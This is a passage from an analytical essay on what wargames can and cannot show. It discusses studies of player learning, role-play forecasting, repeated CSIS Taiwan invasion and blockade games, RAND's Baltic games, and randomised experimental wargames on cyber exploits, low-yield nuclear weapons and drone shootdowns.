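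Play does produce fresh evidence about one subject, the players' own behaviour. Downes-Martin argues that people can't reliably predict their own decisions under different information, let alone other people's. That is a reason to pay less attention to the decisions and more to how players read or misread what they saw, especially the gap between what Red intended and what Blue thought Red intended. Interviewing Blue's officers beforehand could not have revealed that they would take Red's minefield broadcast for a bluff, because they hadn't misread anything yet. The sceptic's objection therefore seems right about ministries and opening hours but wrong about misunderstandings.

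Even evidence about behaviour depends on who is playing. Downes-Martin warns that games about new concepts fill up with people who wrongly think they are experts. In one game, several players claimed world-class expertise in twenty or more novel concepts. Such a game mostly shows how beginners would struggle with the concept, and a sponsor could easily conclude from it that the concept doesn't work.

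Downes-Martin also argues that a wargame can "never provide evidence for something, only against", because each game follows one path through an enormous number of possible decisions. That is right about a claim such as "this plan will work", but too strong as a general rule, since a single game can show that something is possible.

### Measuring players before and after

Organisers rarely measure what players learn. *From Paper to Platform* (2024) describes a search of the Scopus citation database that found 418 papers on tabletop exercises, few of which analysed data on learning. Organisers mostly collected feedback on the exercise and on how useful participants found it. Such feedback can overstate or understate learning. *Wargaming Preferences* (Rosen and Kerr, 2024) cites a Harvard physics class in which students thought they had learned less from an active session, although tests showed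 they had learned more.

To get evidence beyond opinions about the games, Barringer and Whaley took fourteen questions from the situations in the first eight MIT games and compared the answers of people who had played the relevant game with everybody else's. The answers were broadly alike, and Barringer and Whaley took this as a sign that playing through a crisis doesn't narrow players' imaginations. However, the groups of players were often smaller than ten, and nobody had asked them the questions before they played.

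Two of the games give conflicting evidence about Levine's fear that players come to expect whatever they have played out. In the game about a revolt in Iran, American and Soviet forces both intervened, yet none of its eight players thought this likely in a real revolt, compared with 12 of the 60 other respondents. In the game about Angola, a civil war set off a chain reaction across black Africa, and all eight players thought this likely in reality, compared with 34 of the 62 others. The Angola answers fit Levine's fear, but with fourteen questions there is perhaps a one in five chance that at least one would show a gap that wide by luck. The Iran answers are equally weak evidence against it.

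Teachers have measured this better. At the Naval War College, some seminars studied the 1944 Battle of Leyte Gulf through reading and discussion, while others also played a tabletop game of it called *War at Sea*. Rosen and Kerr report that players answered test questions better than they had before the game, and better than students in the other seminars. They also cite work by Adam Wunische in which students made immediate gains from both a lecture and a simulation, but only those in the simulation retained what they had learned.

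The Leyte Gulf comparison has two weaknesses. Instructors chose whether to use the game, so the players may have had more enthusiastic teachers. The game also typically took two extra seminars, or six hours, so some of the gain may have come from spending longer on the battle. Giving the other students six more hours of discussion would have controlled for the extra time.

Even a perfect classroom experiment would not answer the sceptic's main objection, because the instructor must already know the answers to mark the test. A rise in scores shows that students have learned what their teacher knew. That is a good reason to use games in teaching, but it is not evidence that a navy can learn something from a game that nobody in the navy already knows.

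Changes in opinion are harder still to interpret, partly because people drop out. *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026) surveyed 256 Australian students before a game about manipulating social media, and 83 afterwards. It matched each student's answers from before and after, which is the right way to measure change among those who stayed. But if the students who got the most out of the game were also the most likely to answer the second survey, the average change will look larger than it was across all the players.

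Opinions can also shift without a game. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) followed 89 people who attended an event at Harvard. Afterwards, 31 were more confident in their estimates of the risk and 7 were less so, and confidence rose most among those who had known little about the subject. A wargame with no comparison group could produce the same pattern simply because the players had spent an evening on the topic.

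Players may become more confident after a game without becoming more accurate. Under the Brier score, a player who raises their estimate of an event's probability from 60 to 80 per cent should expect a better score only if the true probability is above 70 per cent, the midpoint of the two estimates. If it is below 70 per cent, the game has made the player's forecast less accurate. Surveys before and after play can measure the change, but researchers need to know what actually happened before they can call it learning.

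### Asking people and having them act

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, came closest to directly comparing role-play with asking people for predictions. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) used six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise, including a nurses' pay strike and a dispute between American football players and team owners. Some participants read a description and predicted the decision using their own judgement. Game theorists made predictions from the same material. Other participants role-played the people involved, and the decision they reached counted as their forecast.

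Averaged over the six conflicts, the role-players' decisions matched the real ones 64 per cent of the time. The game theorists were right 37 per cent of the time and the people using unaided judgement 28 per cent. The choice of conflicts might have put the game theorists at a disadvantage, so Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, added three conflicts of types that game theorists preferred. Across these three and five from the earlier research, role-players were right 62 per cent of the time and game theorists 31 per cent.

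Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, collected 106 forecasts from experts and found that their unaided judgement was little better than guessing. Green and Armstrong (2009), in *Role thinking*, then tested the common advice to put yourself in the other person's shoes. They asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 novices to think through how each party would see nine conflicts. The experts were right 31 per cent of the time and the novices 33 per cent, compared with 28 per cent expected by chance. Groups who acted out the roles were right 60 per cent of the time.

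Green's results are hard to reconcile with the sceptic's view that players learn nothing new. The role-players in his studies were students with no special knowledge of the conflicts. Unlike the solitary forecasters, they had someone to argue with, who refused offers and made threats. Apparently people can produce a realistic outcome together that they can't foresee alone, as one would expect from Schelling's case for separated teams. The studies also compared play with actual events, which is the kind of comparison Brewer wanted.

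The role-play studies don't show that military wargames forecast well. The 158 role-play forecasts in the first study covered only six conflicts, so the result could depend heavily on which conflicts were chosen. Most were disputes about pay or business between a few parties who could settle them by talking. The role-plays were also much simpler than a game with frigates, minefields and an umpire's tables, where a wrong number could produce a wrong outcome even if the players' decisions were realistic. A cheaper method also achieved part of role-play's advantage. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, people who used structured analogies, a formal comparison with similar past conflicts, were right 45 per cent of the time.

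Players can also produce good information and refuse to believe it. Green describes Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company whose executives played the managers of rival generating companies before a new market opened. Their behavior in the game differed so much from how they thought the market would work that they ignored the result, at some cost to the company. A manager later said that the exercise "had already foretold the future". One success remembered afterwards is weak evidence of accuracy, but it does show that a game can contradict its players' beliefs without changing them. Similarly, according to War on the Rocks, American wargames about Vietnam repeatedly indicated that bombing would lead to a quagmire, with little sign that key decisions changed. But the Hoover Institution notes that senior officials often rely on lessons from games they played in, and that a vivid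 game can persuade them more than a model does.

### A test of discovery

Forecasting panels and wargames usually answer different questions. Good Judgment Open's *Will there be a lethal confrontation between the national military forces* (2025) asked forecasters whether Taiwanese and Chinese forces would clash, with at least two deaths, before 1 October 2026. A wargame about Taiwan often begins with such a clash, and players decide what each government does next. To compare the two methods fairly, the panel would need a question such as "If there is a clash, will an American warship open fire within fourteen days?", and nobody could score the answers unless a clash took place.

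A better study would use problems whose answers researchers can check. They could plant the Saturday problem by giving each member of a three-person team one of the facts, then randomly assign teams to three conditions. Some teams would play the strait game, and others would discuss Blue's plan for the same number of hours. For the rest, an analyst would interview each member separately and read all three sets of notes. If 60 per cent of the game teams and 30 per cent of the discussion teams found the problem, about 42 teams in each condition would give the researchers an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

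Planted facts can test whether play helps people combine what they know, but not whether it brings up problems that nobody had thought of. To test the second, the teams could work on a real plan that a navy is about to try in a field exercise. Before and after the session, every player and designer would privately list what might go wrong and give each item a probability. Judges who don't know which team had played would cross out anything that appeared on an earlier list, and the exercise would show which of the remaining problems were real. False alarms need counting too, because a team that lists two hundred new dangers will probably be right about a few.

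## Games played many times under the same rules

Someone who watches a single wargame can't tell a typical result from a fluke. In one of 24 runs of a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, China lost its invasion fleet in the first turn because the Chinese player had tried to defend China's own coast and invade at the same time. Many other Chinese strategies led to much better results for China. A sponsor who saw only the run in which China lost its fleet might have concluded that any invasion would collapse within days.

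The game came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy research institute in Washington. Its designers published their rules and results in unusual detail, so it is a good case for examining how far repeated play can yield probabilities.

### The case for counting results

A battle forecast has to allow for luck in combat and for the commanders' choices. A mathematical model handles luck well but can produce absurd choices. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes a simulated air force that runs out of long-range missiles while the enemy's ships still have plenty. The model keeps sending in aircraft until the ships have shot them all down, whereas a human player would look for another target.

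Human players also cut down the number of games worth playing. There are at least 10¹²⁰ possible games of chess, but most include moves that no decent player would make, and competitive players nearly always choose from a few openings. If war is similar, a few dozen games between competent players could cover much of what real commanders might plausibly do. Repeating the game under the same rules with different players lets freak dice rolls average out and brings in new strategies. Some evidence also suggests that play can match real decisions, as Green's role-players did about 60 per cent of the time.

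Cancian and colleagues think a series of games can offer insight into "the distribution of outcomes for a future conflict". The argument assumes that the rules are roughly right, that players choose roughly as real commanders would, and that the game is played enough times. No single run has to be realistic in detail.

### How the CSIS game worked

The game is set in 2026 and starts from the assumption that China has decided to invade. Players acted as military commanders, not heads of government, so they made no political or nuclear decisions. They moved aircraft squadrons and groups of ships on a map of the western Pacific, and battalions on a separate map of Taiwan. Each turn represented three and a half days, and most runs covered about three weeks of fighting.

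Written rules and dice settled nearly every battle, and umpires used their own judgement only when players did something the rules didn't cover. When there was a good historical parallel, the designers used it. For example, they based China's capacity to land troops on the landings at Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands. Otherwise, they estimated how likely each weapon was to work and combined the estimates. Most rules drew on both methods.

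The rule for missile attacks on ships shows how this worked. Suppose China fires 25 supersonic missiles at a group of American warships. CSIS assumed that 15 per cent of them malfunction at or soon after launch. The ships fire two interceptors at each missile, and each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting, so both miss 0.3² = 9 per cent of the time. Another 10 per cent of the missiles fail to find their target, and last-ditch defences and jamming stop 70 per cent of those that remain. The designers added a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophic mistake by either side and converted these probabilities into a table for a twenty-sided die. A roll of 1 to 6 means no hits, 7 to 13 means one, 14 to 17 means two, 18 or 19 means three, and 20 means the whole group is destroyed.

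Because CSIS published these steps, anyone can check them. Multiplying 0.85 × 0.09 × 0.9 × 0.3 gives each missile about a 2 per cent chance of getting through, or roughly half a hit per salvo. Yet the table averages about one hit, roughly twice as many, even without counting the roll that destroys everything. The higher average may be more realistic, since the designers suspected that their figure for interceptors was optimistic. But if the table is wrong, every run repeats the same error, so playing more games won't reveal it.

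Weapons data can be wrong by far more than that. Before the US Air Force sent one type of air-to-air missile to Vietnam, tests suggested it would hit its target 92 per cent of the time. Analysts found after the war that it had hit 13 per cent of the time.

### What happened in the 24 runs

The designers gave each assumption its most plausible value and called the combination the base scenario. In it, Taiwan resists, the United States joins the war at once, and Japan lets American aircraft fight from bases on its soil and enters the war if China attacks its territory. The designers ran this scenario three times and changed at least one assumption in each of the other 21 runs.

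| Scenario group | Runs | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Base scenario | 3 | 2 decisive Chinese defeats, 1 stalemate trending against China |
| Assumptions favouring China | 18 or 19 | 3 decisive Chinese defeats, 7 stalemates trending against China, 2 unclear stalemates, 3 stalemates trending towards China |
| Assumptions favouring Taiwan and its allies | 2 | 2 decisive Chinese defeats |
| Taiwan fights alone | 1 | Chinese victory |
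| "Ragnarok" | 1 | Chinese victory |

(The designers created Ragnarok, which takes its name from the last battle in Norse myth, to find out what China would need in order to win against the United States. It kept American aircraft out of Japan and neutralised American bombers.)

Cancian and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the scenarios favouring China. They report 19 runs in one place and 18 in another, but only 17 would bring the total to 24, and the results they list account for 15. This hardly affects their argument, because China won none of these runs, but it does affect percentages, since three decisive defeats could be anywhere from 16 to 20 per cent of the group.

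Successful defence also involved very heavy losses. In every run of the base scenario, the United States lost two aircraft carriers and between 168 and 372 aircraft. About 90 per cent of the aircraft that the United States, Japan and Taiwan lost were on the ground when Chinese missiles hit them.

Cancian and colleagues are mostly careful about prediction, writing that their method "is not predictive" and that the numbers from individual runs are not statistically significant projections. Yet their main finding is a conditional claim about likelihood. They conclude that China is "unlikely to succeed" in 2026 if Taiwan resists, the United States joins within days and with its full capabilities, it can use its bases in Japan, and it has enough long-range anti-ship missiles. They reached this conclusion by watching the games and judging what had driven the results, not by calculating it from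 the number of Chinese defeats.

News coverage can easily omit a wargame's conditions and caveats. Taiwan News reported that a member of CSIS "predicts" that Taiwan could hold out for only three months without American military intervention. CSIS had played that scenario once, and in that game Chinese forces took the presidential palace in Taipei after ten weeks.

### From a share of runs to a probability

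China won two of the 24 runs, or 8 per cent, but that share depends on how often CSIS chose to play each scenario, so it doesn't estimate China's chance of winning. CSIS played so many runs with assumptions favouring China because China had done badly in the base scenario and the designers wanted to see whether that result would hold. If they had played "Taiwan fights alone" ten more times with the same result, China would have won 12 of 34 runs, or 35 per cent, without any change in the real military balance.

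To get a probability, an analyst has to weight each scenario by how likely it is in the world, however many times anyone has played it:

P(outcome) = Σ P(scenario) × P(outcome | scenario)

Σ means adding up over all the scenarios, and the last term is the chance of the outcome if that scenario occurs. The scenarios must not overlap, and together they must cover everything that could happen, including peace. Here is the calculation for a Chinese conquest of Taiwan by invasion over some period, with invented numbers.

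| Scenario | Chance of scenario | Chance of conquest within it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No invasion | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Invasion, US fights from Japan | 3% | 10% | 0.3% |
| Invasion, US fights without Japanese bases | 0.5% | 70% | 0.35% |
| Invasion, US stays out | 1.5% | 95% | 1.43% |

The total is about 2.1 per cent. If further games convince the analyst to lower the 10 per cent to 5 per cent, the total falls by only 0.15 percentage points. If the analyst instead doubles the chance that the United States stays out, and lowers the chance that it fights from Japan by the same number of percentage points, the total rises to about 3.4 per cent. In this example, a better understanding of politics in Washington would improve the forecast more than a better wargame.

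Games can at most help estimate the chance of conquest within each scenario. The probability of each scenario must come from other sources, such as intelligence, history or a panel of forecasters. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?*, a review of published forecasts and scenarios, found that their writers all considered an invasion less likely than a blockade. This helps in weighting the scenarios but doesn't give a probability for either. Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, said at CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) for a later game that people spend too much time on the likelihood of such events, since it depends on what is happening in the world at the time. That is reasonable advice for someone preparing a fleet, but a forecaster needs the probability of each scenario to estimate the overall chance of conquest.

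Even within a scenario, a game only gives the chance of an outcome under its rules and with its players. When a rule is uncertain, the results should be weighted by the probability that the rule is right. For example, nobody was sure how well the JASSM-ER, a missile the United States has thousands of, could hit moving ships. The base scenario assumed that it could. In three runs where the designers changed only this assumption, China suffered one decisive defeat and two stalemates trending against it. An analyst who thinks the missile has a 60 per cent chance of working against ships should combine the two sets of results in that proportion. Playing more games can't establish the 60 per cent, because the players don't test the missile.

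The phrase "most likely scenario" can also mislead, because the base scenario could be more likely than any other single combination of assumptions and still probably not happen. CSIS identified 25 uncertain assumptions. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all 25 were right would be 0.9²⁵, or about 7 per cent.

Other games about the same war have produced very different results. David Ochmanek, an analyst at RAND, said in 2019 that when the United States fought Russia and China in RAND's games, it "gets its ass handed to it". Cancian and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Many games cover only the first few days, when American forces are at their weakest, and in many classified games umpires decide the results by judgement. Some designers deliberately make games hard to expose weaknesses. Ochmanek later said that the games the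 United States loses don't necessarily show how a real war would go. A count of American defeats across all these games would mostly reflect what the sponsors had wanted to find out.

### How much three runs can show

China failed to win in any of the three base runs. Suppose an analyst ignores everything except that count and treats the runs as independent. If China's true chance of winning under those rules is *p*, the chance that it fails three times in a row is (1 − *p*)³. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this falls to 5 per cent:

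*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

Three identical results in three runs can't rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a 63 per cent chance of the opposite result. Ten identical results lower that upper limit to 26 per cent, and it takes 59 to get it below 5 per cent. The limit is the highest chance the results leave open, not a best guess. China could be the favourite under these rules and still fail three times in a row by bad luck more than one time in twenty.

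The designers can fairly reply that they know more than who won. In all three base runs, China lost at least 90 per cent of its large amphibious ships, and only aircraft could supply its forces ashore. Three crushing defeats are stronger evidence than three narrow ones, and the designers could see why each happened. But this extra confidence also depends on the rules, because if they let missiles sink ships too easily, China's losses will be heavy in every run.

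The runs weren't fully independent either. CSIS used a core group of players who had helped design the game and knew which strategies had worked before. Their experience made play faster and prevented beginners' mistakes, but it could also lead them to settle on the same few strategies. The designers brought in outside players partly to counter this. They also made small changes to the rules as experts pointed out mistakes, although they state in their summary that the same rules applied from the first run to the last. When outside players ran out of time, staff sometimes played a few more turns, and staff judged the final result. If three runs were so alike that they counted as one, the upper bound would be 95 per cent.

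Sometimes a result recurs because the designers fixed it. To save time, CSIS worked out China's opening bombardment before play and used the same result in every run, so Taiwan always lost most of its navy at the start. Repeating the game therefore added no evidence that this loss was likely.

### Nuclear war and blockade

The invasion game left out nuclear decisions, so CSIS held another series in 2024 in which players could use nuclear weapons. Three of its 15 runs ended in nuclear catastrophe. The runs show that players trying to win a war over Taiwan can end up in a nuclear catastrophe, but not that the risk of one is 20 per cent. Even if the runs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate inside the game would be about 4 to 48 per cent, and that rate applies only once a war over Taiwan has begun.

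*Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) reports 26 runs of CSIS's next game, which dealt with a Chinese blockade in 2028. In 21 of them, the designers fixed how far each side could escalate, from Chinese coast guards boarding merchant ships to missile strikes on the Chinese mainland. (The briefing at the launch counted 19 such runs, which doesn't fit the total.) In the other five, the players chose for themselves. Two of these ended in general war, with American missiles hitting the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan. In others, the players found a way to limit the violence.

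By fixing the level of escalation, CSIS could see which side would be losing at each level and so be tempted to escalate further. When China used submarines and mines and the United States stayed out, for instance, Taiwan lost 40 per cent of the ships bound for its ports. But these 21 runs can't show how often a blockade would escalate, because the players weren't allowed to escalate. Only the five free runs give evidence of that. Two of them escalated, which is compatible with a rate inside the game anywhere from about 5 to 85 per cent. Cancian concludes that a blockade creates pressures to escalate that are "difficult to contain". The reasons players gave for escalating, and the losses that made them want to, support this conclusion better than the number of runs that escalated.

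Some of the most useful findings hardly depended on the players. Taiwan ran out of natural gas after about ten days in every scenario, mostly because it stores so little. In the report on the invasion game, the designers had found that China probably had enough ballistic missiles to cover the parking areas of every military airfield in Japan, and they pointed out that this finding came from their modelling and not from the wargame.

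### Sixty hours to Tallinn and Riga

Between summer 2014 and spring 2015, RAND ran a series of games about a Russian invasion of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. *Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank* (Shlapak and Johnson, 2016) reported that Russian forces never took longer than 60 hours to reach the outskirts of Tallinn and Riga, the Estonian and Latvian capitals. Shlapak and Johnson suggested that about seven brigades, three of them heavily armoured, might prevent a rapid defeat if they were in place when the fighting began.

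Many people took the result as a forecast. The Kyiv Post ran a headline saying that NATO would lose a war in the Baltics. RAND had somewhat encouraged this reading by describing the games as an examination of the invasion's "shape and probable outcome". The details also changed as others repeated them. In an academic study of the game's influence, Regnier writes that the game suggested the Baltic countries could fall under Russian control within 36 hours. Reaching the edge of a capital is different from controlling a country, and a forecaster would need a separate probability for each.

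Sixty hours was the time in the slowest run, so it is a poor guide to the longest an invasion could take. If *n* runs are independent and played under the same conditions, the next run has a 1 in (*n* + 1) chance of being slower than all of them, because any of the *n* + 1 runs is equally likely to be the slowest. After ten runs, that chance is about 9 per cent, but it applies only to invasions in the game, not to real ones.

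Still, the result seriously challenged the view that NATO's existing forces could hold. A wide range of experts had played both sides, and no defender had kept the Russians away from the capitals for three days. A critic would have to explain which rule was wrong or what the players had missed.

Much of the criticism was instead about the Russian threat and how NATO should respond to it. Michael Kofman, writing in War on the Rocks, questioned whether analysts understood what a war with Russia in the Baltics would look like, and whether NATO could deter one by stationing enough troops there to block an attack. In their reply, *In Defense of a Wargame*, Mueller, Shlapak and colleagues (2016) reduced the arguments against reinforcement to three: Russia had shown no sign that it would attack a NATO member, reinforcing the region might provoke the war it was meant to prevent, and the harder problem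 was small incursions, to which NATO would struggle to agree on a response.

All three objections concern how likely the scenario is. The games assumed a Russian invasion, so the 60-hour figure could be exactly right even if Russia has no intention of invading. Playing the same invasion another hundred times would not show how likely it is.

The formula does show what the two sides would have to argue about. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Russia has a 2 per cent chance of invading and a 95 per cent chance of succeeding if it does. The risk of a successful invasion is 1.9 per cent. If seven more brigades cut Russia's chance of success to 40 per cent, the risk falls to 0.8 per cent, if the chance of an invasion stays the same. For provocation to cancel out the benefit, the brigades would have to raise the chance of an invasion to 4.75 per cent, more than double. This counts only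 successful invasions, though a failed one would be terrible too. The games can help estimate Russia's chances of success with and without the extra brigades, but settling the argument about provocation requires evidence about how Russia's leaders think.

### What repeated play supports

Repeated play is well suited to supporting conditional statements. In the CSIS runs, for example, Chinese players failed in three attempts to keep enough ships afloat to win under the published rules, with the United States fighting from Japan from the outset. This is a weaker claim than "China would probably lose", but anyone who disagrees can examine the rules, change one and play again.

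Repeating a game can also show which assumptions matter, especially when a large effect has a visible cause. In the two runs with assumptions favouring Taiwan's side, the designers found that better American fighters and better-trained pilots made little difference, because there was little air-to-air combat in the play and most American aircraft were lost on the ground. Spreading aircraft over more airfields did reduce losses. A defence ministry could reasonably use these findings to decide what to study next, or even what to buy, without knowing the probability of a war.

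Claims about smaller effects are less certain. Most of the 21 runs changed several assumptions at once, because testing every combination of 25 yes-or-no assumptions would have taken about 33.5 million games. A computer can try far more combinations than people can, but it also has to make the players' decisions. The players also differed from run to run. Cancian and colleagues warn that if one team fires its missiles quickly and another saves them, the difference may be unrelated to the assumption that changed between the two runs. They describe isolating causes as the aim of experimental wargames and don't claim to have done so.

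Cancian and colleagues list the use of Japanese bases among the conditions for defeating an invasion of Taiwan, and they give strong reasons, since American fighters have few other places within reach of the island. But Ragnarok, the run they describe in which Japan kept American forces out, also neutralised the American bombers. We therefore can't tell how much of China's victory in that run was due to the missing bases and how much to the missing bombers. To find out, the designers would have had to remove one at a time, play each version repeatedly, and assign players to the versions at random.

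## Games designed as controlled experiments

In an experimental wargame, researchers run the same game repeatedly, change one factor between versions, and assign players to versions at random. The idea predates the term. *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter, 1990) described a RAND crisis game that let researchers change a key variable and "rerun" the game, with a system for recording play for later analysis. Interest revived in the late 2010s, once online games had become cheap to build. *Next-generation wargames* (Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues, 2018) argued that such games could produce enough data for proper statistical analysis.

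### From a hypothesis to a comparison

In the strait example, forty teams play Blue, and half of them hear Red's broadcast about the mines. The researcher hypothesizes that the broadcast makes Blue more likely to sail on because Blue takes it for a bluff. The broadcast is the treatment, and the teams that don't hear it are the control group. Everything else stays the same. Each team records its decision on a standard form, and the researcher compares the share of teams that sail on in each group.

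The random draw matters because players differ. If naval officers arrived first and all took the version with the broadcast, any difference between the groups' results might come from the officers rather than the broadcast. After a random draw, the groups can still differ, but only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how much difference chance is likely to make.

In the strait example, 15 of the 20 teams with the broadcast sailed on, compared with 8 of the 20 without it. The difference is 35 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 6 to 64 points. The broadcast probably has some effect, but 40 teams are too few to tell whether it is small or very large.

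Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, add that a game should record as much as possible automatically and should not nudge players towards the hypothesis. Neutrality proved difficult in early tests of their own game, where invented countries changed how people played if they looked a little like real ones. The designers therefore redrew the map and made sure no country was red. Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021), in *Wargaming as a Methodology*, treat experimental design as a matter of degree, which seems right because few games meet every requirement.

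### Effects and levels

This kind of experiment estimates how much a condition changes decisions. Forecasters usually want to know how often leaders will make a given decision, and a game can get either one right while getting the other wrong.

Write *g* for the share of teams that sail on in the game, *w* for the share of real governments that would do so in the same situation, and *b* for the game's bias, so that *g* = *w* + *b*. With A for the version with the broadcast and B for the version without it, the effect in the game is

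*g*_A − *g*_B = (*w*_A − *w*_B) + (*b*_A − *b*_B).

A bias that is the same in both versions of the game cancels out when we compare their results. The results of the strait experiment appear below, beside two hypothetical versions of the real world.

| | With broadcast | Without broadcast | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the game | 75% | 40% | 35 points |
| Real governments are more cautious in both conditions | 45% | 10% | 35 points |
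| Real governments can see the mines by satellite | 20% | 20% | None |

In the cautious world, the game overstates by 30 points how often governments sail, but its estimate of the effect is exactly right. In the world with satellites, a real government doesn't need to interpret the broadcast, so the game is wrong about both the effect and how often governments sail. The researcher can't determine which of these worlds is the real one through random assignment or by adding more teams.

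A further complication arises when the real rate is very low, because the experiment fits two readings of the broadcast's effect equally well and they then give different results. Suppose governments without a broadcast sail on only 5 per cent of the time. If the broadcast adds 35 percentage points, the figure with it is 40 per cent. If the broadcast instead multiplies the odds, the figure is only about 19 per cent, since the odds of sailing on in the game were 3 to 1 with the broadcast and 2 to 3 without, a ratio of 4.5.

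Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues (2020) correctly write in *Experimental Wargames to Address the Complexity—Scarcity Gap* that an experiment can have internal validity, meaning that the treatment caused the difference within the game, even if players don't act as they would in the real world. But anyone who wants to apply the effect outside the game has to argue that this bias in players' behavior is about equal in both versions of the game. Whether that is plausible depends on the treatment.

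### Cabinets with a cyber weapon

The International Crisis Wargame tested whether hacking makes nuclear war more likely. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on games with 580 players in 115 teams, held in locations including the Naval War College, Stanford, Norway and Argentina. About 16 per cent of players described themselves as nuclear experts. Each team of four to six played the cabinet of "Our State", whose neighbour had seized a disputed region. In a second scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. Teams chose from sixteen possible actions and wrote out a plan. Facilitators read from a script to keep sessions alike. The Hoover Institution has put the script and the other materials online.

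The game randomly gave each team an "exploit", a "vulnerability", both or neither as its treatment. An exploit was a way to hack into the systems that controlled the neighbour's nuclear weapons and stop it from launching. A vulnerability meant that the neighbour could do the same to the team.

| Team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
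| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Much of the earlier literature had predicted that a vulnerable state would strike first, for fear of losing the ability to strike. None of the teams with only a vulnerability struck first, and several of their players explained that they doubted their weapons would work. Some vulnerable teams worried the researchers by planning to let junior commanders launch nuclear weapons or to automate the launch.

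Schneider and colleagues call the study "quasi-experimental" and give these percentages without significance tests. A rough check is possible if the four groups had about 28 teams each. In that case, about nine teams used nuclear weapons, and all nine had the exploit. If the exploit made no difference, all nine would have it, or all nine would lack it, less than once in 300 random draws. The gap in nuclear alerts is much weaker evidence, since one that large would occur by chance nearly one time in five. The gap between 21 and 11 per cent could easily be due to chance too.

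The comparison shows that the exploit changed behaviour, but not why. Schneider and colleagues attribute the aggression to overconfidence. However, the teams' handout said the exploit had a high probability of success, so a team that relied on it may have just believed the handout. In the second scenario, a little over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway, which is better evidence for overconfidence.

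The researchers deliberately made the cyber weapon unrealistically powerful, reasoning that if even this had no effect, weaker ones would hardly matter. This strengthens the finding about vulnerability, because even an extreme vulnerability didn't provoke a first strike. But it weakens the finding about the exploit, whose effect might be much smaller with a weapon a real state could build.

### Low-yield nuclear weapons in an online game

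Researchers at Berkeley and the US national laboratories built SIGNAL, a three-player game on a map of hexagonal spaces. Reddie and Goldblum (2023) used the online version in *Evidence of the unthinkable* to test an old dispute about nuclear weapons with limited effects. Some strategists think such weapons make nuclear use more tempting, while others think they deter war because threats to use them are more believable.

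Players came from a university laboratory, from Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs and from other volunteers. Over five rounds they traded, threatened and attacked one another, scoring points for infrastructure, resources and keeping their territory. Two of the three players in each game had nuclear weapons. In 209 control games, those two had only high-yield weapons, each of which permanently destroyed six spaces. In 216 treatment games, they also had a low-yield weapon that destroyed one space, and another that knocked out the infrastructure on a space.

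Reddie and Goldblum's regression implies that players used nuclear weapons in about 73 per cent of games in both groups. The confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 8 percentage points lower to 9 higher, so the experiment rules out a large effect within this game but not a modest one.

The game's design affected the 73 per cent figure, so it is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a real confrontation goes nuclear. A nuclear card cost about as much to play as other military cards, and to avoid biasing the result, the designers included no penalty or norm against playing one. The fixed number of rounds also mattered, because in about 12 per cent of the control games players used nuclear weapons only in the final round, when nobody could retaliate.

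The high level of nuclear use also weakens the test of low-yield weapons' effect. One reason to fear these weapons is that they could erode the taboo against nuclear use by killing fewer civilians. SIGNAL represents civilians only as a population figure tied to each player's infrastructure, and most games without these weapons still went nuclear, so there was probably little taboo to erode. The bias is therefore unlikely to be the same in the versions with and without them.

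Reddie and Goldblum also put a similar choice to 208 people in a survey about an imaginary crisis. Among those with only high-yield weapons, about 33 per cent recommended using a nuclear weapon at some point, compared with 64 per cent of those who also had the limited ones. These results differed from the game's in both the rate of nuclear use and the effect of having limited weapons. Respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked without facing any consequences. When the researchers counted only people who ranked a nuclear option first, the figures fell to about 9 and 15 per cent, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

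In a separate article, Goldblum and Reddie say that with SIGNAL they found "some support" for the theory that low-yield weapons make nuclear use more likely. The survey does provide some support, but the estimate from the online game is about a tenth of its standard error, so it provides none.

### Who was on the aircraft

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) used far fewer players, but they were more like the people who would advise on a real crisis. The 28 participants, all with military experience, formed seven teams, each playing a planning cell at a US air operations centre. In the scenario, an invented country called Katunia had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft, and the teams had thirty minutes to recommend a response. Four teams were told that the aircraft was a drone, and the other three that its crew of four had all died.

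All three teams that lost a crew recommended air strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. Lin-Greenberg considers the sample too small for statistical inference, but luck seems an unlikely explanation. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes regardless of which aircraft they lost, random assignment would give exactly those three the crewed aircraft one time in 35. The size of the effect is much less certain. At the 95 per cent level, the results are compatible with a true rate of recommending strikes as low as 37 per cent after the loss of a crew and as high as 53 per cent after the loss of a drone.

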